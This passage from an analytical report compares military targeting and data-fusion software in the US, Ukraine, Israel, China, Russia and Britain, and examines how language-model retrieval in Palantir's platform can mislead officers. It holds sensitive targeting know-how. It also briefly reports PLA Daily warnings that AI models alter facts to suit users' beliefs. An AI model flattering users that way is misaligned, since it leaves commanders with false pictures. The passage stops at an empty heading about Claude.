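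A single platform would still save a lot of work. Staff could enter a report once, instead of converting and matching it again in each command's system. Officers who changed posts would already know the software, and testers would have fewer systems to examine. That could help the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI, which had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

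On the other hand, officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared being locked into one supplier. A fault like the open access in the Army's prototype would also be much worse in a system that held every command's data. One product may not suit everyone either, since MSS runs in the cloud, which works less well for a tank company in the desert than for a headquarters with good connections. The 2027 request includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections.

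Anduril and Lockheed Martin built rival prototypes of the Army's Next Gen C2 system for two divisions. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to supply one data layer for both (Breaking Defense, *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, 2026). More than 60 companies contribute to the wider system, and the Army says it will keep adding and dropping suppliers.

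This looks like a better model than either extreme. Units need to agree on which object a report describes, when someone saw it and who may read it, because a mismatch can put two launchers on the map instead of one. Using the same application or radio matters less. But the arrangement protects the Army from dependence only if the Army can also replace the supplier of the data layer. The 25th Infantry Division tested Lockheed's data layer and is due to move to Anduril's, which should give an early indication of how hard such a change is.

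## How do Ukraine's Delta and GIS Arta work in the war?

Ukraine's Delta system lets drone crews, analysts and commanders work from the same record of a target without retyping it. In May 2026 Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate that Delta connected "every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform" in one network, and added, "Ours does not" (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026, *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*). He overstated Delta's reach, because many Ukrainian soldiers still use other apps.

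### From a volunteers' map to a ministry order

A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka built the first version of Delta. In 2014 the group was flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Its reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and targets had often gone by the time a gun could fire. The group therefore made a shared digital map on which people could mark targets. Yaroslav Honchar, one of the group's founders, says NATO paid for the work but the Ukrainian army clung to paper maps and radios for years.

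When Russian columns advanced on Kyiv in 2022, Honchar used Delta to combine military intelligence with tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. Within days, Ukrainian troops were attacking the weaker points in the advance. The software was still new to most of the army, and The Japan Times (2022) reported that it had been used little in combat when headquarters sent it to the southern front that summer.

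The Ministry of Defence took over Delta in 2023, and the defence forces formally adopted it in August 2024. On 6 August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, announced that he had signed an order to introduce it at all levels, and that it would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces. Rozouvan wrote in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU* that it was unclear when the rollout would be complete or whether Delta would become the main command system.

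### Kropyva and GIS Arta

Kropyva began as a ballistic calculator for gunners and grew into a map app that almost every front-line unit has. In May 2025 it had hundreds of thousands of users, while Delta had tens of thousands, according to research by Ukrainian security expert Kateryna Aniskina, as summarised in Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Soldiers can load data from Delta into Kropyva and mark objects on its map without a connection, but the app does not exchange data with neighbouring battalions. Two battalions a kilometre apart may therefore have different enemy positions on their screens.

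GIS Arta has the narrower job of matching guns to targets. It grew out of a calculator that Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer and self-taught programmer, wrote in his spare time around 2013. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) explains how it works. Artillery units mark themselves as available, much as taxi drivers do in an app. Drones, radars, satellite images and observers with phones supply the targets. When a user selects a target, the software highlights the batteries within range, and an algorithm weighs the target's type and position and the ammunition each unit has. It might assign a mortar team to fire on soldiers in the open and a howitzer battery to fire on a vehicle. It can also assign several guns in different places to one target, and each can then move before the Russians fire back.

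New America puts the time from acquiring a target to a fire mission at "as little as 30 to 45 seconds". This is a best case, and New America doesn't say who measured it. It also appears to stop when a battery gets its orders, before the crew has aimed and fired. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps gave Méheut and Konovalova a more complete figure: the time from the report of an enemy position to the first shells has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. But that officer's unit uses Delta, so the two figures may not describe the same system. The developers of ARMOR, another artillery app, claim a similar cut, from about 30 minutes to between five and seven. Software has clearly shortened the process by minutes, but none of these accounts separates its effect from that of more drones, better connections and years of practice.

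GIS Arta is probably no longer one of the main systems. Ukrainska Pravda's *DELTA in top-3 most popular combat system in Ukraine* (2024) describes a survey of about 10,000 soldiers in which the three most used systems were Delta, Kropyva and Virazh Planshet, an air-defence program. The summary of Aniskina's research covers those three and several smaller ones but does not mention GIS Arta. Some batteries may still use it. The problem it solved has also become a smaller part of the war. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in early 2026 that drones were destroying more than 80% of targets.

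### One target in Delta

In the summer of 2026, soldiers of the First Separate Assault Regiment watched live drone video in an underground command post. Software drew green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces and orange ones where it was hard to tell the two apart. A frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees.

A duty officer typed the soldier's coordinates into a computer, and a diamond appeared on every nearby unit's map. Within minutes three attack drones were on their way. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

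The orange frame is a sensible design choice because it shows users when the software's result is uncertain. It does not help with the vehicles and weapons that the software misses, which are about three in ten of those visible in the video, by the ministry's own figure.

James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes the same process in a Modern War Institute article. An operator selects perhaps 30 video feeds by unit and area. Avengers, Delta's detection software, scans the connected feeds in the background and flashes an alert when it finds a probable vehicle. The operator looks at the image and classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, sometimes just as "car" or "unknown". The table combines Andreasen's account with the reporting from the command post.

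| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws frames and sends alerts | Choose the feeds and look for what has no frame |
| Identify | Suggests a label | Check the image and classify the object |
| Record | Places the marker on the map | Enter the object and decide who should see it |
| Assign | Shows the target to units with permission | Decide whether to strike, and with what |
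| Strike | Can hold a drone on its target for the last seconds | Fly the drone |
| Confirm | Stores the video and the result | Watch the video and accept or reject the claim |

Experienced pilots often fly the last seconds by hand as well. Andreasen writes that they hit more often that way, partly because a person notices when the automatic tracker has locked on to the wrong object.

Other users can add to the record after the first entry. When an officer clicked on a red diamond that marked a Russian howitzer, a panel showed when it was first sighted, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how many times. The next crew can therefore avoid wasting a drone on a wreck or repeating an attack that has already failed. In another case, Delta combined scattered sightings that meant little on their own and revealed a hidden artillery crew.

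Much of the speed comes from letting the commander responsible for an area approve strikes there. In the usual American process, a report goes up to a headquarters and an order comes back down. In Ukraine, the local commander can attack a valid target with whatever weapon is available, while higher headquarters watch and can redirect the effort. Fewer people therefore examine each target before the strike, which is riskier in a village where civilians remain than in an open field between two armies.

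### What the 2026 figures count

In June 2026, Ukrainian forces recorded 200,218 drone hits in Delta (more than 6,600 a day), up from 105,798 in January. Users add more than eight million objects to the map each month, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

The total covers confirmed drone strikes on personnel, vehicles, weapons and shelters, as well as Russian drones that Ukrainian forces shot down. A hit in this count does not necessarily mean a destroyed vehicle or a dead soldier. In an earlier set of about 820,000 reports, which the ministry describes as a year's total, almost 240,000 (29%) concerned personnel. The rest concerned equipment, shelters, drones and other targets.

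To confirm a hit, a unit submits at least two videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one case from April, the attack drone's camera showed a soldier starting to run before the picture cut out, and a surveillance drone then filmed the body. Analysts in Kyiv check thousands of claims a day and mark each as "hit" or "destroyed". One analyst said in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that artillery was the hardest to judge because the Russians hide and dig in their guns so well. The two-video rule presumably excludes some real hits, for example when fog or jamming prevents a second drone from filming the result.

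The eight million objects are harder to interpret because the ministry does not define an object. They amount to about 40 for every recorded hit. In 2024 CSIS reported more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, which may be a narrower category. Roughly 270,000 new objects a day are too many for any headquarters to look at, so what an officer sees depends heavily on filters for area, type and age.

Delta also records drone missions through its Mission Control module, which began as a timetable where drone crews entered when and where they would fly, so that Ukrainian units would not jam each other's drones or compete for radio frequencies. In early 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence made the module the standard way to report drone operations and abolished two paper forms. The ministry says a dashboard now gives everyone from battalions to the General Staff the same results within minutes.

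RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reports that users entered more than 1.8 million mission results into the module in September 2026, up from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. Recorded hits only doubled between January and June, so much of the ninefold rise probably came from units that were already flying but had not previously reported in the module. By 1 October, the module held records of over three million strike missions and nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions. Dividing hits by strike missions would not give a success rate, because many early missions are missing and several drones may attack one target.

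### Points for recorded hits

Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, units also earn points for confirmed results, including most recorded hits, and spend them in an online shop, Brave1 Market. The BBC found more than 1,600 products there in 2025, and the ministry pays the manufacturers. In the first months of 2026 the programme delivered over 181,000 drones, ground robots, jammers and other items, and 95% of drone units had joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

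Officials keep the current point values secret but have disclosed some. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points, a damaged tank 20 and a rocket launcher up to 50. The reward for killing a soldier had risen from 2 points to 6. That autumn officials doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, which raised it to 12 for an infantryman. An analyst in Kyiv said that capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

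These changes alter how much a crew gains by looking for one kind of target rather than another. When a soldier was worth 2 points, a tank was worth as much as 20 soldiers. Now that a soldier is worth 12, a tank is worth little more than three, if its own value has stayed the same. Officials want this effect. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the programme and is now defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." The head of Brave1, the agency behind the programme, said the values were changed to reflect conditions on the battlefield, where the Russians had pulled their vehicles back and were sending small groups forward on foot.

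Vitaliy Deynega, founder of a large charity that supplies the army, argues that units now take their priorities from the points table instead of their commander. In dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, he asks why Ukraine is losing towns if its drone units have become so efficient. He notes that a unit earns no points for preventing Pokrovsk from being outflanked or for using drones to control the roads around it.

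Soldiers have complained about more direct distortions. One told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. Under a post by Fedorov, a user who identified himself as a soldier wrote that reconnaissance earned no points, but that everyone flew to a target once reconnaissance had found it, and that friendly drones had collided and exploded. Another commenter said that units now shared information less often. dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* collected these anecdotal comments without verifying the commenters' military service.

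The best-documented case dates from December 2024, when one brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most successful drone units. Neighbouring units doubted the claim. Butusov found in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had done well but had recorded some dead soldiers several times. It had also listed two four-man assault groups whose deaths its video did not show, and an undamaged armoured vehicle. Officials deducted 300 points, tightened their checks and let units see their neighbours' claims. The case may not be typical. Control was weaker than usual that month because the president's office had taken over drone distribution from Fedorov and it was unclear who was in charge of the verification team. But the case shows that a unit could get false results into the database, and that rival units had the knowledge and motive to object.

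Some commanders deny that points come first. In *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, drone unit leader Andriy Poltoratskyi says that his crews compete with each other but that "the competition stops" when the Russians launch an offensive. The ministry has also answered part of the criticism by rewarding more kinds of work. Reconnaissance teams can now earn points, according to UNITED24 Media, and so can units that move supplies with ground robots. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 82 units logged 4,300 verified supply missions of this kind in two weeks of December 2025.

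Unshared targets are a greater danger to the shared map than false hits. Analysts can reject a bad video, but they have no video of a gun that a crew kept to itself until its own drone was ready. Crews must file a record to earn points, and tired crews had less reason to do so before the programme, so the points have probably made the record of successful strikes more complete. The points may also have made the map of remaining targets less complete, but only comments like those under Fedorov's post address this, and they don't show how often crews withhold targets.

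### Where the map has gaps

Soldiers who use Delta mostly praise it. The commander of the First Separate Assault Regiment's post, call sign Pyrotechnician, remembers long radio exchanges. "Now, you just sit there, you have internet, you open the maps," he told Méheut and Konovalova. Illia Malko, a drone intelligence operator in the Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA, a research institute in Washington, that it was practically impossible to wage war without such systems.

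Pyrotechnician was assuming an internet connection. Delta stores its data on servers abroad, which protects the data from missiles but makes Delta depend on links such as Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian technology charity, says both Delta and Kropyva can work offline. But a sighting that a soldier enters offline will reach other units late.

Russian forces also target the people and equipment that produce the sightings. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how they hunt for drone pilots, radars and jammers, and try to push the pilots back so that fewer drones can watch the front. Groups of two to five soldiers then creep forward under thermal sheeting, which hides their body heat. Larger groups follow on motorbikes and buggies in bad weather. The map is therefore likely to be emptiest just before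 an attack, and officers should not assume that a sector without sightings is empty.

Other gaps come from the number of programs in use. Aniskina describes a "software zoo" in which soldiers run several systems on different devices because the state has set no common standard. An entry in one system may reach another late or not at all. Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* that, as of August 2025, nobody had decided how to fit Delta into armoured vehicles, and that crews would probably get tablets or phones instead.

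The recorded positions of Ukraine's own troops depend on honest reports from their commanders. *Defence in Donetsk Oblast* (Balachuk and Diakonov, 2025) reports that in June 2025 analysts at DeepState, which publishes a widely used map of the front, accused units of the Vuhledar tactical group of repeatedly claiming to hold settlements and positions they did not hold. That December, after the fall of Siversk, the army removed two brigade commanders who had reported troops in empty positions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military dismisses two brigade commanders after Siversk debacle*. Neither account mentions Delta, so the false reports may have been made by other means. But a drone crew searching for Russians has little reason to check whether a friendly trench is occupied, and it earns no points for doing so. Zelensky has separately claimed that Russia manipulates the information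 in Delta, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances*.

### Built from the bottom, ordered from the top

Delta began as one useful product, a map made by Aerorozvidka, and developers added drone timetables, video, chat and detection as the war created a need for them. CSIS compares this growth with that of Amazon, which sold only books at first. A territorial defence battalion wrote the first version of Vezha, the video tool, and the ministry later took it over. The developers released more than 30 updates in 2022 alone. The Pentagon, by contrast, started CJADC2 with a centrally managed plan to connect every service and ally.

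Part of the reason for this approach is that many Delta users are mobilised civilians, with an average age of about 40, who may have used few digital systems even in civilian life. According to Frag Out! Magazine, the developers give these users extensive support and quickly fix the faults they report.

Ukraine's approach does differ from the Pentagon's, but the difference can be overstated. MSS also grew out of one corps' exercises, with programmers sitting beside the soldiers. CSIS itself finds that Delta has developed significantly faster under the ministry than when the volunteers ran it alone. Extending Delta to every level required a ministerial order, and replacing the paper forms required another. Ukraine's experience supports letting users shape a system before it becomes compulsory, but gives little support for doing without central control.

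In a 2025 exercise against NATO forces in Estonia, ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta and worked with Estonian units. Their side eliminated two battalions in a day in simulated attacks, according to CEPA. Andreasen describes a similar exercise in Germany, where a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped an American armoured brigade, and he calls the lesson organisational. These results cannot show how much the software contributed, since the Ukrainians also had years of combat experience, skilled crews and the authority to strike without asking a distant headquarters.

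He nevertheless wants the US Army to license Delta now, and argues that no American test can match four years of war. He accepts that the two countries would first have to negotiate hosting, security and data rights. Delta could spare American crews much of the retyping between their own systems, but it would not settle the Pentagon's disputes over who may see which data.

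## What have Israel, China, Russia and Britain built?

Israel has also used software to sort buildings and people, whereas the American and Ukrainian systems mainly map vehicles, guns and ships. Its Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests structures that armed groups in Gaza may be using, while Lavender holds information about people who may belong to those groups.

### Israel's list of buildings

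The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Gospel as a tool that fuses many datasets and suggests which buildings or other objects an analyst should examine. Israeli target intelligence can include aerial images, intercepts, captured documents and reports from human sources. Under IDF rules, an analyst must check the basis for each suggestion, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike it.

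The IDF first used Gospel in a military operation in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, then its chief of staff, later said that a new AI-based targeting centre had produced 100 targets a day during that year's war in Gaza. The army had previously sometimes produced 50 in a year. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with seven current and former intelligence staff, quotes Kochavi and adds that the centre had hundreds of officers and soldiers. The software alone therefore cannot explain the increase.

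In November 2023 an IDF spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF later denied that the software generates targets on its own. The two statements can both be true if "targets" meant suggestions in the first and officer-approved targets in the second. The legal analysis *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

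The IDF struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said that AI was helping to select many of the targets and that its AI system, Gospel, reduced civilian casualties. Critics called the system unproven. The totals do not show how many targets came from Gospel, and targeting policy had also changed. Of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days, the IDF classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category that +972's sources said included high-rises, banks and universities.

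Five of those sources said that each target file stated how many civilians a strike on a home might kill. If their account is right, officers could see this estimate on screen, and an order such as "Collateral Damage 5" allowed them to strike any target for which it was five or fewer. The IDF says it assesses the expected harm for each strike individually.

### Israel's list of people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples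 of suspicious characteristics include frequently changing phones and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

| Reported figure | Source within +972's report | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four officers | There is no list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| About 10% of them marked wrongly | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | The IDF does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist |
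| About 20 seconds to review each person | One senior officer, "B." | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior member | Two officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account. They disagreed about timing. Several said that commanders approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one said that the mass bombing of junior members took place only in the first week or two.

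In its reply to *The Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that the military had software for scoring people. The evidence that officers barely checked the results is weaker, because it depends on anonymous accounts that the IDF denies.

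Applying the 10% figure to 37,000 people gives 3,700, but this is a rough estimate because the internal check covered a sample taken at one time, and the list grew and shrank as officers moved the threshold. The figure also depends on who counts as a member. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

Even a low error rate can affect many people when software scores a whole population. Those 3,700 people would be only 0.16% of Gaza's residents. If the software wrongly marked twice as many people and correctly marked the same number as before, the share of correct marks would fall from 90% to 82%.

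Lavender's list is a picture of the enemy, like a map, but it shows who the military believes its enemies are instead of where they are. Its size depends on the threshold and on how the military defines a Hamas operative, so the enemy can appear to grow even if Hamas gains no members. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets, and that a broader definition of an operative added police officers and civil defence workers.

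Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. This resembles the swapped track numbers described earlier, where one vehicle's history becomes attached to another. B. said officers checked only whether the person was male, often by listening to a voice, and this check could not reveal that the phone had passed to another man.

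Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. One officer defended the short checks by saying that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time in a war. B. trusted the statistics more than the judgement of a soldier who had just lost a friend. That may be a reason to use software for a first ranking, but it does not justify skipping a check that could show the software had picked the wrong man.

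+972 Magazine's later article *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes another list, a military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the two groups' armed wings. The army confirmed that the database exists. Sources said it was based on the groups' own documents, which the reporters could not verify. It is separate from Lavender and has over 10,000 more names than Lavender reportedly had at its peak. The lists may differ in date and definition, but the gap suggests how much an enemy's apparent size can depend on the counting method.

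### China's requests and its army's doubts

Much of the public evidence on China comes from what its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), asks companies to build. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines a set of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for software to fuse data. The PLA wanted to track ships with several kinds of sensor and to find ground targets by combining satellite images with video. One request was for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location", which is the matching problem described earlier.

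The PLA also requested software to help allocate resources, set military objectives and predict how world events would develop, using news, social media and business data. Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The study gives little detail on how such software would rank targets or plans.

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and only a few for software to assess strike damage. The PLA may still have such software, because the dataset excludes classified purchases. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, since the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

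In 2025 the PLA requested systems built on commercial language models. In August one unit asked for a system based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another request was for DeepSeek-based software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months, and reports that defence companies have won contracts to develop AI tools for the PLA. Contracts are better evidence of adoption than requests, but they do not show that soldiers use the tools. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that procurement documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption.

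A few reports point to Chinese systems closer to field use. Defense One (2025) describes a precision strike system from the arms maker Norinco as part of a PLA effort to fuse data from operational units. The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute reported that one Chinese brigade was due to receive new tanks, probably in March or April 2026, that would analyse data and share it with other vehicles and infantry. This would give the brigade a shared local picture, a much more limited capability than an AI system that advises a general.

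The PLA's own writings are cautious about such a system. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, for articles on AI and command. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase reflects growing interest in the subject. Lim notes that an official newspaper shows the institution's authorised position, not what officers privately think.

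Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA sees decision software as a way to compensate for weaknesses among its officers. Lim finds almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with AI. They can both be right, because a weak officer can rely on software for much of the reasoning behind an order and still be the one who gives it.

Lim's more important point is that Chinese officers who have seen their superiors removed may exaggerate how ready their units are, and decision software that relies on their reports would reproduce the exaggeration. Software that detects ships or submarines from sensor data is much less exposed to this problem. By January 2026, investigations and purges had removed five of the six men whom Xi Jinping appointed to China's top military commission in 2022. Lim does not measure how often officers lie, but new military regulations at the end of 2025 warned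 against "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently sees a problem. The newspaper discusses both false data and AI, but Lim found no article that connected the pressure on officers to the quality of data for military AI.

Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that *PLA Daily* has also warned that AI models may alter facts to suit a user's existing beliefs. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the US research organisation NBR, lists a lack of trustworthy data and skilled people among the main obstacles to AI-enabled command. There is strong evidence that China wants this software, but only weak evidence that its forces use it.

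### Russia's official and improvised systems

Russian scouts have long used Strelets, including during the war in Syria. This portable kit sends target coordinates to artillery and aircraft. In 2025 Russia's defence ministry promoted Svod, a system meant to combine reconnaissance data into a picture for tactical commanders. An official announcement is evidence of the ministry's intentions, but not of how many units have working equipment or how the software ranks what it displays.

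Russian units also improvised with civilian software, using the chat platform Discord to stream drone video to command posts. When Russia's communications regulator blocked Discord in October 2024, pro-war military bloggers complained that the block had disrupted the units' work. Their complaints are good evidence that some units depended on Discord, but they do not show how well the official systems performed. Russian soldiers can face prosecution for discrediting the army, so a lack of public complaints about a system would not show that it works. Better software would not correct a commander's false report that his troops had captured a town.

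### Britain's ASGARD

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it. The web is meant to connect sensors and weapons across the services, so that a ship or satellite could find a target and an aircraft, drone or cyber operation could attack it. This is close to the Pentagon's aim for CJADC2, but Britain has set a deadline.

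The British Army's ASGARD links sensors, AI-assisted targeting software and attack drones. The army tried an early version during an exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The Ministry of Defence, which also uses Palantir's software, says ASGARD cut the time for targeting decisions from hours to minutes. The trial is evidence of a working prototype, which is stronger than a procurement request. But the ministry owns the programme, and its figure, like the Scarlet Dragon comparison, comes from an exercise and does not measure the accuracy of the targets.

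## What do language models add, and how far can their answers be trusted?

In 2025 the Chinese army asked its suppliers for software that answers questions about intelligence. American officers already have this in MSS, where they can type a question in ordinary English instead of searching the map layer by layer. A language model writes the answer, but the software usually gives it only a small part of the data, so the answer depends heavily on how the software chose that part.

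### From question to answer

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to MSS, according to CSIS. The military's settings are not public, but Palantir's *Retrieval context* explains the main steps in the commercial version.

When an officer asks, "Is the missile battery still at the grain depot?", the software searches the reports before the model answers, and it searches again after every new message. A developer has already chosen which documents and database objects the search covers. In a classified system, the search should also skip anything the officer isn't cleared to see, so two officers with different clearances can get different answers to the same question.

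The built-in search compares meanings, so a report can match without sharing any words with the question. To make this possible, software has already turned each report into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It turns the question into a list too and scores each report against it. A common score is the cosine similarity:

s = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

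Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the report's. The top line multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, a question at (3, 4) and a report at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. A report at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6, against the same question.

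The software keeps the reports with the highest scores. By default it keeps five objects, according to *AIP Agent Studio*, an exchange on Palantir's developer forum. Another exchange, *Questions regarding AIP Threads and AIP Agent Studio*, gives the upper limit as 1,000, though the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, usually fills up first.

The software then adds the retrieved text to the model's instructions, and the model drafts an answer. The model also writes the references, and if they are in the right format, the interface displays them as small bubbles beside the text. A bubble shows which report the model named, but the officer has to open the report to find out whether it supports the sentence.

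### Forty reports, ten results

Suppose forty reports bear on the officer's question and the search returns the top ten, all of which place the battery at the depot. The report ranked eleventh is from a drone team that saw an empty yard, and the twelfth is a villager's account of long vehicles driving to a quarry on Tuesday night. Neither mentions a missile battery, which may be why they scored lower. The model answers that the battery is at the depot and cites the ten reports the search returned.

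Every sentence in that answer can match its source, so an officer who opens all ten references will not find the mistake, which is in the selection of those ten. If seven of them repeat one drone crew's sighting from Monday, the officer also sees ten confirmations when only four are independent.

Chance alone could easily produce this result. If the search ranked the forty reports at random, the probability that both dissenting reports would miss the top ten is (30/40) × (29/39), or 56%. The probability is 76% if the search returns five reports and 24% if it returns twenty. A real search is much better than chance at finding reports on the right subject, but there is no particular reason for it to rank dissenting reports above the others.

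Forty one-page reports come to perhaps 20,000 words, which a current model can read at once. Palantir offers a mode that gives the model the full text of chosen documents, and developers can write their own search function, for example to combine keywords with similarity of meaning. The model receives all of an object's printable properties by default, but developers can choose which ones to include. If a developer removes the date to save space, the model cannot identify the villager's account as the newest.

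An assistant can also query the database directly. Palantir's *Tools* describes an object query that filters records, counts them and follows the links between them. If an officer typed "List every report on the depot since Monday", the assistant could use that tool to return every matching record. The officer's original question looks similar on the screen, but the software may answer it from ten results.

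### When the model can change the map

A language model can also take actions. In Palantir's commercial product, a developer can let the model edit data, either automatically or after the user confirms. Other tools let the model start operations in Palantir's other applications or pause to ask the user for clarification. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio*, which covers the product formerly called Agent Studio, describes this ability to read and write data as a way to automate tasks.

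If the model proposes changing the battery's status to "confirmed at depot" and the edit runs automatically, the new status appears on the shared map, where the next officer's search may retrieve it as if it were fresh evidence. Requiring a person to approve the edit is better because it makes someone responsible for it, but that person is looking at the same ten reports. A "View reasoning" panel, which lets the user examine how the model reached its response, would mainly help an officer who already suspected that the search had been too narrow.

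The commercial documentation shows what the product can do. It does not show which edits the Pentagon allows a model to make in MSS.

### The tools in MSS and GenAI.mil

CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that names several language-model tools in MSS. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Maven Agent Studio gives them assistants with access to the organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build functions around a language model without writing code, perhaps one that reads each new report and pulls out the place and date.

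Another tool, Machine-Assisted Disclosure, helps staff release intelligence to allies, and its library of release policies uses a language model. A wrong answer from the model could lead staff to expose a secret or withhold a warning an ally needs. But a release officer can check the answer against a written rule, which is easier than checking where a missile battery is.

This documentation is better evidence than Palantir's demonstrations, although Palantir produced both. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives possible courses of action and starts carrying one out from the same screen. CSIS describes the scenario as an illustration of capabilities that Palantir planned for the future. Two examples in a March 2026 Palantir blog post are closer to working software. In one, another firm's AI sends its detections to MSS, and an assistant answers questions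 about them. In the other, an assistant receives detections from drones and recommends what to do next.

Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Katrina Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An analyst can check those patterns against the images. Intentions don't appear in images, so a fluent but mistaken account of them is much harder to catch.

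GenAI.mil, a separate service, is the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools. Defense One reports that by September 2026 it offered tools from OpenAI and xAI as well as Google's Gemini. Cameron Stanley said it provided "real, no-kidding frontier AI algorithms" inside a government environment. His department was also exploring pilot programmes that would use AI to help draft contracts and give legal advice, with people still involved. Even this office work could affect the operational picture. If a staff officer uses a chatbot to shorten a report and files only the short version, later searches will miss whatever the chatbot left out.

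O'Donnell (2025), in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, reports that Marines in the Pacific went further and asked a model to interpret intelligence during a test run. The trial shows interest in the field, but it doesn't show how often the model's interpretations were right.

### What did Claude do in the Iran war?

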